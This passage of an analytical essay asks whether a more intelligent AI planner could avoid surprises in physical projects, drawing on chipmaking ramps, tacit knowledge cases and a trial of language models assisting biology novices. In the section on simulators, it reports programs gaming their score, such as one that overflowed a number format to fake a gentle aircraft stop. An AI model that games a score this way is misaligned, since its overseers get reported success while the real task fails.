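### What could a more intelligent team do faster?

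A more intelligent team could design better experiments. If it wants to test three independent changes that would each need 128 batches when tested separately, it can give every batch a random combination of old and new settings and test all three changes with the same 128 batches. It can also stop a test early once the answer is clear. Bohn found that engineers used such methods rarely and inconsistently, partly because they didn't know them.

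Better measurement often saves more time. If engineers want a more even coating, they can measure its thickness right after the coating step, before hundreds of later steps add noise. They can also run test wafers through only the few steps that matter. Both methods require knowing how the thickness affects the finished chip, and a more capable AI might supply that knowledge.

Diagnosis can be quicker too. If the bad wafers in many batches all passed through the same one of four identical machines, a program that searches the plant's records could find that pattern within seconds.

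Faster thinking does not make wafers move through the plant faster. Suppose a wafer takes 12 weeks to go through the plant, and a team needs two weeks to interpret each result and plan the next experiment. The team completes 3.7 rounds a year. An AI that did the thinking instantly would complete 4.3. If a shortened test took one week instead of 12, the team would complete 17 rounds a year and the AI would complete 52. Faster thinking helps much more when the physical part is short, so an intelligent planner would work on shortening the test first.

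The AI could also run many experiments at once, but they would compete for the same machines and use up wafers that the plant could otherwise sell. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, because nobody can tune step 600 properly while step 200 is still changing.

In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) found that yields improve because of deliberate work to improve them, and that engineers learn little from production volume alone. This favours the view that intelligence matters when scaling up production, because a plant with better engineers should learn more from the same number of wafers. Hatch and Mowery also found that some of the knowledge is specific to the place where engineers developed the process, and is lost when the company moves production elsewhere.

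### Copy Exactly

In its technology journal, the American chipmaker Intel (1998) reported that performance dropped predictably whenever the company moved a new technology from development into a factory. On a graph of yield over time, the drop and recovery formed a U, which employees called the "Intel U".

Engineers had treated each move as a chance to make improvements. They bought newer machines, adjusted recipes and fitted the process to the habits of the receiving factory. Each change looked sensible, but they interacted with one another and with things nobody had thought important, such as air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water. In one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect.

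Intel's answer was a policy called Copy Exactly. A new factory had to copy everything that might affect the process, including the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, unless copying was impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. If a measurement in the new factory didn't match, engineers had to find the cause rather than adjust another setting to make it match, because that adjustment could upset something they weren't measuring.

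The policy spares engineers from having to know which details matter, and it makes faults easier to find. If two factories differ in 30 ways, there are 435 pairs of differences that might be interacting to cause a problem, compared with three pairs if they differ in three ways. At one factory, engineers had so few differences to check that within a week they traced a subtle fault in the chips' metal wiring to a typing error in a recipe.

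Engineers disliked the policy. In a talk published by STVP (2024), an entrepreneurship programme at Stanford University, an Intel speaker recalled being asked whether staff could vote on it. He told the 21 people in the meeting that they could, but that he had 22 votes. He described factories with the same paint and tiles, and said the policy "drives a lot of our people nuts" because they wanted to adjust things locally.

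Their complaint has some merit. A good local idea had to wait until every factory could adopt it, and the policy was unsuitable for developing new processes. Identical factories also share faults, so a single cause is more likely to disrupt several at once. But Intel reported that new factories began to match the development line's yield from the first wafers. This is the company's own account, and because it compares different generations of technology, other improvements may have helped. The reasoning behind the policy is still sound. A planner could copy fewer variables if it knew which of a thousand mattered, but it would need experiments to find out.

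### A hard ramp and an easier one

Intel's recent 18A process was a much harder case, because Intel had no working factory to copy. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* explains that 18A introduced a new type of transistor and moved the power wiring to the back of the chip.

Intel began early production of Panther Lake, its first 18A laptop processor, in April 2025. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yield Reportedly Just 10% at Risk Production* (2025) cites a Reuters report that yield was about 5% in late 2024 and had risen to only about 10% by the summer of 2025. Intel usually wants more than 50% before it increases production. The company disputed the figures but did not give its own, according to TechSpot.

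The reported yields are hard to reconcile with Intel's earlier claims. HotHardware's *Intel's Alleged 18A Chip Manufacturing Struggles* notes that in September 2024 Intel announced a defect density below 0.4 per square centimetre. At that density, the Poisson formula gives a yield as low as 10% only if a chip measures almost 6 cm², and the parts of a laptop processor are far smaller. Perhaps many chips worked but were too slow or used too much power to sell. Companies also calculate yield in various ways, according to sources quoted by Calcalist.

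In November 2025 an Intel executive said that yields typically improve by about 7% a month as a new process ramps up, and that 18A was now improving at that rate, according to HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength*. The next spring, Intel's finance chief still described "a lot of volatility", with some wafers yielding much less than others. The chief executive concentrated on reducing this variation. It is the kind of noise that Bohn measured, and his work would support that response.

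By November 2026, Intel's chief executive put the 18A yield at 70% (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). Yields had been low and hard to predict when he took over in early 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. At the usual rate of improvement, 7% of the current value each month, yield would have risen from 10% in August 2025 to only about 28% by November 2026. So either 18A improved about twice as fast as usual, or the 10% and 70% figures measure different things. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since neither figure is precisely defined in its source.

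The first Arizona plant of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which used a process already running in Taiwan, had a much easier start with its yield. Trial production began in April 2024, and by October the yield was about four percentage points higher than in comparable Taiwanese plants, according to a TSMC executive cited in TrendForce's *TSMC's First Plant in Arizona Achieves Early Chip Production Yields* (2024). TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* claims only "comparable" yields and says high-volume production began in the last quarter of that year.

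| | Intel 18A | TSMC's first Arizona plant |
|---|---|---|
| Main novelty | Transistors and power wiring | Location, workforce and suppliers |
| Early production | April 2025 | April 2024 |
| Yield within about six months | About 10%, disputed by Intel | About four points above Taiwan |
| Later yield | 70% in November 2026, according to Intel | Comparable to Taiwan, according to TSMC |

TSMC's delays in Arizona came before it made any wafers there. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) says that TSMC's early American projects took up to three years to build. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs* says that the company postponed full production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers. The annual report's statement that the plant started "earlier than scheduled" must refer to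 the revised schedule.

Hartware reports that TSMC now builds a plant abroad in four or five quarters instead of about six, because it has gained experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management. A planner that could learn these things from other people's records might have saved some of that time on the first plant. But the equipment still takes a long time to install and adjust. In October 2026, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*, the building for the second Arizona plant was complete and workers were moving in the machines. TSMC expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at least eight months later, and even that was slightly ahead of its plan.

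A slow increase in production can ruin a company that has borrowed against its future output. The Swedish battery maker Northvolt produced its first cells at a large new plant in late 2021 but never came close to the volume it had planned. BMW cancelled an order worth about €2 billion in 2024, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. Heavy debt and an overambitious expansion also contributed to the failure.

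### Has AI made factories learn faster?

For decades, chip plants have used computers to adjust their processes. For example, a controller measures a coating after each batch and changes the machine's settings for the next one. This corrects slow drift, such as that caused by a part wearing down.

But a controller that reacts too strongly can increase variation. If the thickness varies purely at random, with no drift, correcting the whole of the last error every time adds the previous batch's random error to the next batch's own, which doubles the variance. If the yield's variance doubled too, the engineers' experiment would need 800 batches with each recipe instead of 400. Correcting only a fifth of the error each time raises the variance by just 11% and still removes drift eventually. An AI that could tell drift from chance would do better than either method, which is a plausible way for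 greater intelligence to speed up learning.

One controlled comparison suggests that algorithms can reduce the cost of developing a process. In 2023 Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes chip equipment, described in *Nature* a contest in which engineers and optimisation programs tried to tune a simulated etching step as cheaply as possible. The engineers did better at first, when there was little data, and the programs did better near the end, when the settings needed fine adjustment. Having an expert start and a program finish cost about half as much as using the expert alone. Because the contest covered only one simulated step, it did not measure the yield of a real plant.

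Manufacturers also use digital twins, which are simulations updated with measurements from a real plant. The idea is older than the name, and in 1998 Intel's journal claimed that simulating factory operations could save hundreds of millions of dollars, because a trial that took months in a plant took minutes or hours on a computer. Most of its examples concerned scheduling and the use of machines, which are easier to simulate than the chemistry that determines yield. A twin also can't show the effect of a cooling hose that its designers left out of the simulation.

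Companies that sell AI to factories often report higher yields, but comparing yields before and after installation proves little during a ramp, when yields are usually rising anyway. At the 7% monthly improvement that Intel called typical, a yield of 40% would reach 49% in three months even if the software did nothing. A fair test would apply the software to some batches and not others over the same period, and run long enough to distinguish its effect from random variation. Plants have the data to do this, but they treat yield as a trade secret, so outsiders have little evidence of how much AI has helped.

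## Can an AI supply know-how that nobody has written down?

Intel told its factories to copy even the bends in the pipes because nobody could list which details of the process mattered. Written instructions for physical work often leave out such details, and people usually learn them by working beside someone who can already do the job. Language models learn mainly from text, which may not contain what experienced workers know.

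### What people know but cannot say

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have "tacit knowledge", as the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) recounts. Polanyi summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This covers both facts that nobody has written down and skills that can't be taught through words alone. A baker may know, without having recorded it, that the oven runs ten degrees too hot. An AI could learn this by asking, or from a thermometer. The baker can also feel when the dough is ready, but calling it "springy" won't enable a beginner to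 recognise it. Beginners learn by handling many batches while someone tells them which are ready. An AI would need a sensor that measures stretch and a similar set of labelled examples.

The bread may also depend on minerals in the local water without anyone at the bakery knowing. This isn't strictly tacit knowledge, because nobody has it. A new branch in another town may fail because the water there lacks those minerals, and no interview with the baker could reveal the cause.

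Collins has since put more weight on knowledge that belongs to a community. He said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that learning science is more like learning a language or culture than collecting separate facts. According to a review by Keith Taber, Collins's 2010 book argued that machines lack this shared knowledge and so can't do things that depend on interpreting a social situation. Language models have become much better at such tasks since 2010, so this part of the argument looks weaker, but most manual skill is still missing from text.

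### The laser that nobody could build from the literature

In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He later visited five more in North America. He could tell which laboratories had acquired the skill by whether their lasers worked.

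Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or somebody had moved between the two laboratories. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed and the builders had to go back with more questions.

The people they asked didn't know everything that mattered either. One laser worked because of its transformer's inductance (how strongly it resists changes in current), which people then thought was insignificant. A Canadian researcher recognized its importance only because of his earlier experience. Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed and they gave up.

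Written guidance could also make the work harder than necessary. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

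Some of the missing knowledge was not hard to put into words. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that articles gave enough detail to prove a result but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Rivalry and ignorance of each other's work also limited what laboratories shared. The six British laboratories other than the most advanced one formed 15 possible pairs, and in eight of these pairs the laboratories had not heard of each other's work on the laser. When Collins told them about it, they made no new contacts.

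An AI that could read every laboratory's notebooks might have shared the banister-rail trick at once, and might even have calculated how precise the electrodes had to be. The transformer would have been harder, because people rarely write down details they consider insignificant.

Collins's sample was small, and he didn't claim that building the laser from publications was impossible. A British and a French laboratory built a more advanced version within six months of the Canadians, so some groups could work out much of the method themselves.

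### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s and later dismantled the main plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type, the W76, and needed to make Fogbank again. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

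NNSA reconstructed the process from historical records. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes the result, citing a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The new material was purer than the old, but the warheads needed the old level of impurity to work as intended, so NNSA had to revise the process until the product was just as impure.

Like the minerals in the baker's water, the impurity had a function that the instructions didn't mention. If the original workers had trained successors in the same plant, they would probably have kept producing it without knowing that it mattered. An apprenticeship can preserve such details because apprentices copy whole habits, including the parts that nobody understands. A planner that redesigns a process from its stated purpose may remove such details while trying to improve it.

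NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the normal difficulties of starting a complex process, which retirements had made worse. It also said the new material was at least as good as the original. NNSA's denial is compatible with the Los Alamos account, because a recipe can seem complete to its writers and still omit an impurity they never meant to add.

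GAO blamed poor risk management for the resulting delay. NNSA had planned to open a new plant early enough for two years of practice, but the plant started about a year late. The agency interrupted work at a small pilot plant to pay for other programmes. It also put off developing a substitute material because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. When the final batches proved faulty in March 2007, NNSA had little time left to respond.

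The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read GAO's findings as evidence that bad planning mattered at least as much as lost expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* similarly argued that the existing programme only needed to give the problem some emphasis. Planning alone would not have identified the impurity, but more trial batches at the pilot plant might have exposed the problem when it was still cheap to fix.

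### Can a society forget how to make something?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned the know-how from the old one, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted them back would have to reinvent them to some extent rather than simply copy them.

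The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* points out that a spy gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American design in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, a copy of that design, still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Weapons designers interviewed in the United States insisted that their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country had full design experience.

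Critics can reply that rediscovery is easier than discovery, because a later team knows it can be done and has textbooks and far better computers. The Soviet delay is also weak evidence, because the war had devastated the country and much of the effort went into producing plutonium, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge.

An American experiment in the 1960s supports the critics. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design a credible one using only public information. They succeeded, but nobody built their design, so the experiment tested what people can work out from books and calculations, not their workshop skills.

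Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back* contrasts the writer Jonathan Schell's view that the knowledge can't be erased with Christopher Ford's warning that relearning it could be terribly hard. Both can be right. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that somebody willing to take short cuts might produce a crude device fairly quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, makes the more modest claim that the loss of tacit knowledge is one of several changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse. That claim is easier to defend because it treats lost know-how as something that takes time and money to recover. Fogbank fits this claim too, since NNSA took about eight years to make the material successfully again, though it spent part of that time building the plant.

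### A trial with 153 beginners

None of these cases involved AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no experience to two groups. One group of 76 had internet access alone, and the other 77 people also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

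The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind widely used in research. Few people in either group completed it.

| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12% | 27% |
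| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time.

In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it included no effect and some harm. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. AI probably helped somewhat, but it did not turn beginners into competent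 laboratory workers.

Part of the explanation may be that text is a poor way to teach physical skills. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show how someone holds a flask or what healthy cells look like. The models could interpret photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one.

Yet tacit knowledge can't explain the whole result. Cell culture was easier than expected and was where AI helped most, even though it was supposed to depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor. For DNA assembly, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which are mistakes about facts that people can write down. The beginners may not have known enough to notice them.

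This also limits what the trial can show about newer models, which may make fewer factual mistakes. Its upper estimate of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models used by people who had four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case for later systems. On the other hand, the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately, so success would not have shown that a beginner could carry out a whole project.

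### Robots at the bench

An AI that can direct a robot doesn't have to teach a beginner. In November 2023, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described one such system, the A-Lab, in *Nature*. Robots mixed and heated powders and examined the products with X-rays. Software chose recipes based on published work and tried new ones when those failed. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as new.

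Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reviewed the X-ray results and concluded in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software had often matched the X-ray patterns badly. The predictions also assumed that each element had its own place in the crystal, but similar elements often share places at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of mixing. Ceder's team accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said its aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

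The robots handled the powders well enough to produce samples, but the system lacked an experienced chemist's sense of when a result looks wrong. The critics explained their objections in detail, so developers can turn at least some of them into checks in the next system.

Language models now direct some automated experiments too. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making protein outside living cells. Robots ran them in six rounds and returned the results to the model. The companies said this cut the cost of making a test protein by 40% compared with the previous best. People still prepared and loaded the materials, and a result for one protein may not hold for others.

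In another OpenAI project, reported in December 2025 with the company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. Trained scientists did the lab work. These are company results, without a comparison group like the one in the novice trial, but they fit Hong and colleagues' suggestion that experts get more from AI because they can judge its answers and ask better questions.

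### Can sensors and repeated trials replace an apprenticeship?

Automation can remove the need for some manual skills. In the novice trial, so few people measured small amounts of liquid accurately at first that the researchers relaxed the entry requirement on the second day. Laboratory robots routinely measure such amounts accurately, and engineers can copy a robot's settings to another machine of the same model, which they can't do with a technician's skill. Laboratory robots have more trouble handling soft or irregular materials, as do robots in homes and factories.

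Repeated trials can also uncover details that nobody has recorded. Suppose one laser works, a copy of it doesn't, and the two differ in 30 ways, only one of which matters. An experimenter can change half of those features in the copy to match the original, then test whether the copy works. Either result rules out about half of the remaining differences, so five rounds are enough to find the cause.

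This is much slower if success depends partly on luck. One of Collins's interviewees said that large lasers worked perhaps one day in five. At that rate, a correct copy would fail 13 days in a row about 5.5% of the time, so the experimenter would need 14 failed days to be 95% confident that something was still wrong. Five rounds could take 70 days. As in a chip plant, faster thinking alone would not shorten this, though building several copies would.

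The search also fails if the cause isn't among the 30 known differences, which may be what happened to the group whose "exact" copy never worked. More sensors make such an omission less likely. For example, chemical analysis can detect an impurity that no apprentice would see. But measuring more things produces more false leads. If an AI checks 1,000 irrelevant measurements against the results, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to matter, about 50 will look important by chance. The AI then needs further experiments to rule them out.

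GPT-5 could try 36,000 mixtures because each one was small and robots could run thousands in a round. A factory that makes one expensive batch a month can't learn that way. If its experienced workers are about to retire, filming them at work and keeping samples of their materials may do more to save the process than a better AI could after they leave.

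## Does greater intelligence shrink the gap or move the surprises elsewhere?

Suppose an AI helps a bakery halve the number of bread batches that go wrong. The owner uses the savings to start making wedding cakes, which fail more often than bread, and a year later the bakery throws away as much as before. The AI has reduced surprises on a fixed task but not overall. Neither result shows whether any planner could avoid surprises altogether. People often use evidence about one of these three questions to argue about another.

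### More knowledge from the same data

A more intelligent planner might face fewer surprises because it could learn more from the same observations. *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines a humanity with an average IQ of 140 that receives pictures from another universe. The pictures arrive as flickering stars, one bit per second, and each takes about a month and a half. The second comes ten years after the first, and within 128 bits physicists can tell that one of their two leading theories is wrong. After the third, they have to revise their equations. From the fifth onwards, the pictures look almost exactly as they expect.

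Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that one more bit of data can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But this limit leaves a lot of room for improvement. Suppose one pump out of 1,000 is faulty. Finding it by testing one pump at a time takes about 500 tests on average, but a mechanic who can test any group of pumps together, and learn whether the faulty one is among them, needs only ten.

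*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, a reply by a computational physicist, argues that extra data often add little. After 20 frames of a video of a falling apple, an observer already knows that the apple is speeding up steadily, so the 21st adds almost nothing. The video also can't show that masses attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. To measure such a weak pull, Henry Cavendish had to build equipment with a 160 kg ball and a case that kept out the wind. The physicist also admits that the pictures of an apple and some grass that readers were asked to study were computer-generated, by programs that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

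Yudkowsky's defenders reply that general relativity may look simple to a mind fluent in the mathematics. But one of them declines to defend the claim about three frames, saying it may be an overstatement.

The dispute matters less for physical plans than it seems. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so a clever observer can learn about them in many places. But observations made elsewhere don't help determine the state of a particular pump, and Yudkowsky agrees that data with no connection to a fact can't reveal it.

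### Better experiments and safer plans

A planner can also collect the missing data. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on what very capable AI could achieve, Amodei expects AI to design and direct experiments and invent new ways of measuring, rather than only analyse what people have already measured. He gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

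Amodei thinks such delays show a shortage of insight, and that many more talented researchers could make discoveries of this kind at least ten times as fast. He heads Anthropic, so he has a stake in this view. His list also includes only ideas that worked, so we can't tell from it how many equally clever ideas failed for lack of data.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. His evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that used Brier scores, on which a perfect forecaster gets 0 and a random guesser 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. Forecasters would get roughly those scores by always giving the right answer a 65% or 57% chance, respectively. The best forecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead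 than the others were 100 days ahead.

Sotala doubts that the best forecasters considered vastly more factors than the others, and suggests that modest improvements in simulation could extend foresight a lot. But the questions were about politics, such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union. Tripling the range of a forecast in a chaotic physical system would take a far larger gain in accuracy.

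Expertise also helps people notice that their model is wrong. Sotala describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a small fire. He recognised that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known about.

People develop reliable intuition only if they get quick, clear feedback in a field with stable patterns. An AI could practise firefighting on millions of simulated fires, but it would learn what is normal in the simulator, which may leave out features of real buildings, such as basements.

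A planner can also choose plans that need little foresight, as expert pinball players do. For example, a builder who can't forecast rain can put up a roof before pouring the concrete. One reader commenting on Heninger and Johnson suggests that this gets harder when other people are pursuing their own goals. If they can observe and react quickly, they can cancel the effects of the planner's actions even if they are much less intelligent.

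### What intelligence has to wait for

Amodei also describes what would limit a very intelligent AI, using the economists' idea of marginal returns, which is how much one more unit of something helps. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a project that is waiting for an experiment may gain little from more intelligence.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | How intelligence might help later |
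|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take time | Replace some animal experiments with faster methods |
| Need for data | Particle physicists can't choose between their theories | Help to build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another | Very little, in general |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the system of trials |
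| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Amodei expects these limits to slow AI down a lot at first, then less as it finds ways around them. He also expects AI's work on improving AI to help less than people might imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish. A critic in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of his essay, sees no argument that progress would stop near the level of the best humans. This objection matters most for the limits that ingenuity can get around. A much smarter AI might find a substitute for animal experiments sooner, but it would still have to wait for light to arrive.

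Amodei's list gives reasons why some surprises would remain. It doesn't imply that removing one surprise creates another, a stronger claim that needs a mechanism.

### The best-looking plan

A planner that compares many plans tends to choose one that it has overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if the planner's estimates are right on average. Suppose all the plans are equally good and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation *σ*. The plan with the highest estimate is then the one with the largest upward error. With three plans, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85*σ* on average, according to a passage of the paper quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*. The average excess rises to about 1.5*σ* with 10 plans, 2.5*σ* with 100 and 3.2*σ* with 1,000.

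The effect is weaker if some plans really are much better than others. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper replaced some faulty simulation results, but this pattern still held.

If all the plans are equally good, the chosen plan earns less than estimated, but no other plan would have earned more. Overestimates do harm when they lead the planner to pass over a better plan. Suppose a familiar plan is certain to earn $70,000, and 100 new ones would earn $60,000 each. If the planner's estimates for the new plans have a typical error of $10,000, the best-looking one will seem to be worth about $85,000, and the planner will almost always choose a new plan over the better, familiar one.

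A more intelligent planner may compare more plans, which worsens the optimizer's curse, but it may also judge each plan more accurately, which lessens it. In the next example, the plans' true earnings average $60,000, with a standard deviation of $5,000.

| Plans compared | Typical error of an estimate | The best-looking plan seems to earn | It really earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | $77,000 | $63,000 |
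| 1,000 | $10,000 | $96,000 | $67,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $83,000 | $71,000 |

Comparing 1,000 plans instead of 10 raises the disappointment from about $14,000 to $29,000 but also finds a better plan, so a planner can be more surprised and still more successful. Halving the errors as well improves the result further and reduces the disappointment to under $12,000.

The planner can also correct for the curse without any new data about the plans. If it knows that plans of this kind have an average value of *m* and a standard deviation of *τ*, its best estimate for a plan that seems to be worth *x* is

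*m* + (*τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²)) × (*x* − *m*)

In the table's middle row, the fraction is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. The planner should therefore mark the $96,000 plan down to about $67,000, which is what it earns on average. Smith and Winkler call such methods "disciplined skepticism". The methods work only if the planner has a realistic idea of how good plans usually are, which is hard to form for a kind of plan that nobody has tried.

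### Policies that exploit the simulator

Fabio Muratore and colleagues (2018) studied a form of this problem in robotics that they called simulation optimisation bias. Training uses a limited number of simulated environments, so the policy partly fits the quirks of those environments.

Suppose a robot has to choose one grip force for jars that each need a slightly different force, and its penalty is the square of the error. If it trains on *n* jars, its best choice is the average of their ideal forces. When the ideal force has variance *v*, the expected penalty is *v*(1 − 1/*n*) on the training jars and *v*(1 + 1/*n*) on new ones. The expected penalty is therefore 50% higher on new jars than on the training jars when the robot trains on five, but only 2% higher when it trains on 100. Muratore's group therefore kept adding simulated environments until their estimate of the remaining shortfall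 was small enough.

More environments don't help against an error that all of them share. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well by exploiting such errors and may then be dangerous to the real robot and to people near it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects stories of programs that did this. One program, which was supposed to find a gentle way to stop a landing aircraft, used a braking force so large that it overflowed the simulator's number format and registered as almost zero. This earned a perfect score, although a real force of that size would have destroyed the plane.

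A more thorough search is more likely to find such loopholes. Engineers can repair the simulator, or test the winning policy in a second simulator with different errors before they try it on a real machine. A planner that understood physics could recognise that a force of almost zero can't stop an aircraft. But that understanding prevents the failure only if the planner is trying to stop real aircraft rather than just get a high score.

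### Suppressing one disturbance and amplifying another

Control engineers have a theorem under which some disturbances really do move elsewhere. The American engineer Hendrik Bode published it in 1945. Let |*S*(*ω*)| be the factor by which a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency *ω*. A value of 0.1 means that the loop reduces the disturbance to a tenth, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. Under certain conditions,

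∫₀^∞ ln|*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0

The logarithm is negative where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Suppose a loop cuts all disturbances slower than one cycle per second to a tenth of their size. If it spreads the amplification evenly between one and five cycles per second, disturbances in that range grow by 78%. If it can use only the range from one to two, disturbances there grow tenfold.

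The equation holds for a stable feedback loop that is linear (doubling every input doubles every output) and whose properties don't change over time. The machine and controller must also be stable without feedback, and their response must fall off quickly enough at high frequencies, as it does in most real machines. If the machine is unstable without feedback, the integral is greater than zero, so amplification outweighs suppression.

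Even under these conditions, suppressing slow disturbances can be worthwhile, although it amplifies fast ones. Suppose slow disturbances contribute 100 units of variance and fast ones contribute one. The loop that spreads its amplification over four cycles per second reduces the total from 101 units to about four. If these contributions are reversed, the same loop more than triples the total.

Bode's integral gives engineers a common unit for adding up what they gain and lose, which Watts lacked for friction in war. But it is only an analogy for plans. A plan has no fixed linear response, and a planner can change the system by buying a second pump or waiting for calmer weather. The planner can also measure a disturbance before it arrives and prepare for it. The integral doesn't limit any of these actions, so it is no evidence that the total number of surprises always stays the same.

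### Firebreaks in the wrong place

Jean Carlson and John Doyle (1999) proposed a more general mechanism, highly optimized tolerance, in which designs tuned to withstand expected shocks can become very fragile to unexpected ones. Their main example was a forest with firebreaks.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a forester has enough firebreaks to divide 100 hectares into 12 patches, and a fire burns the whole patch where it starts. Nine out of ten lightning strikes hit the northern half. The best design has nine small patches in the north and three large ones in the south. The table compares this design with an even one and gives the average area that burns after a strike.

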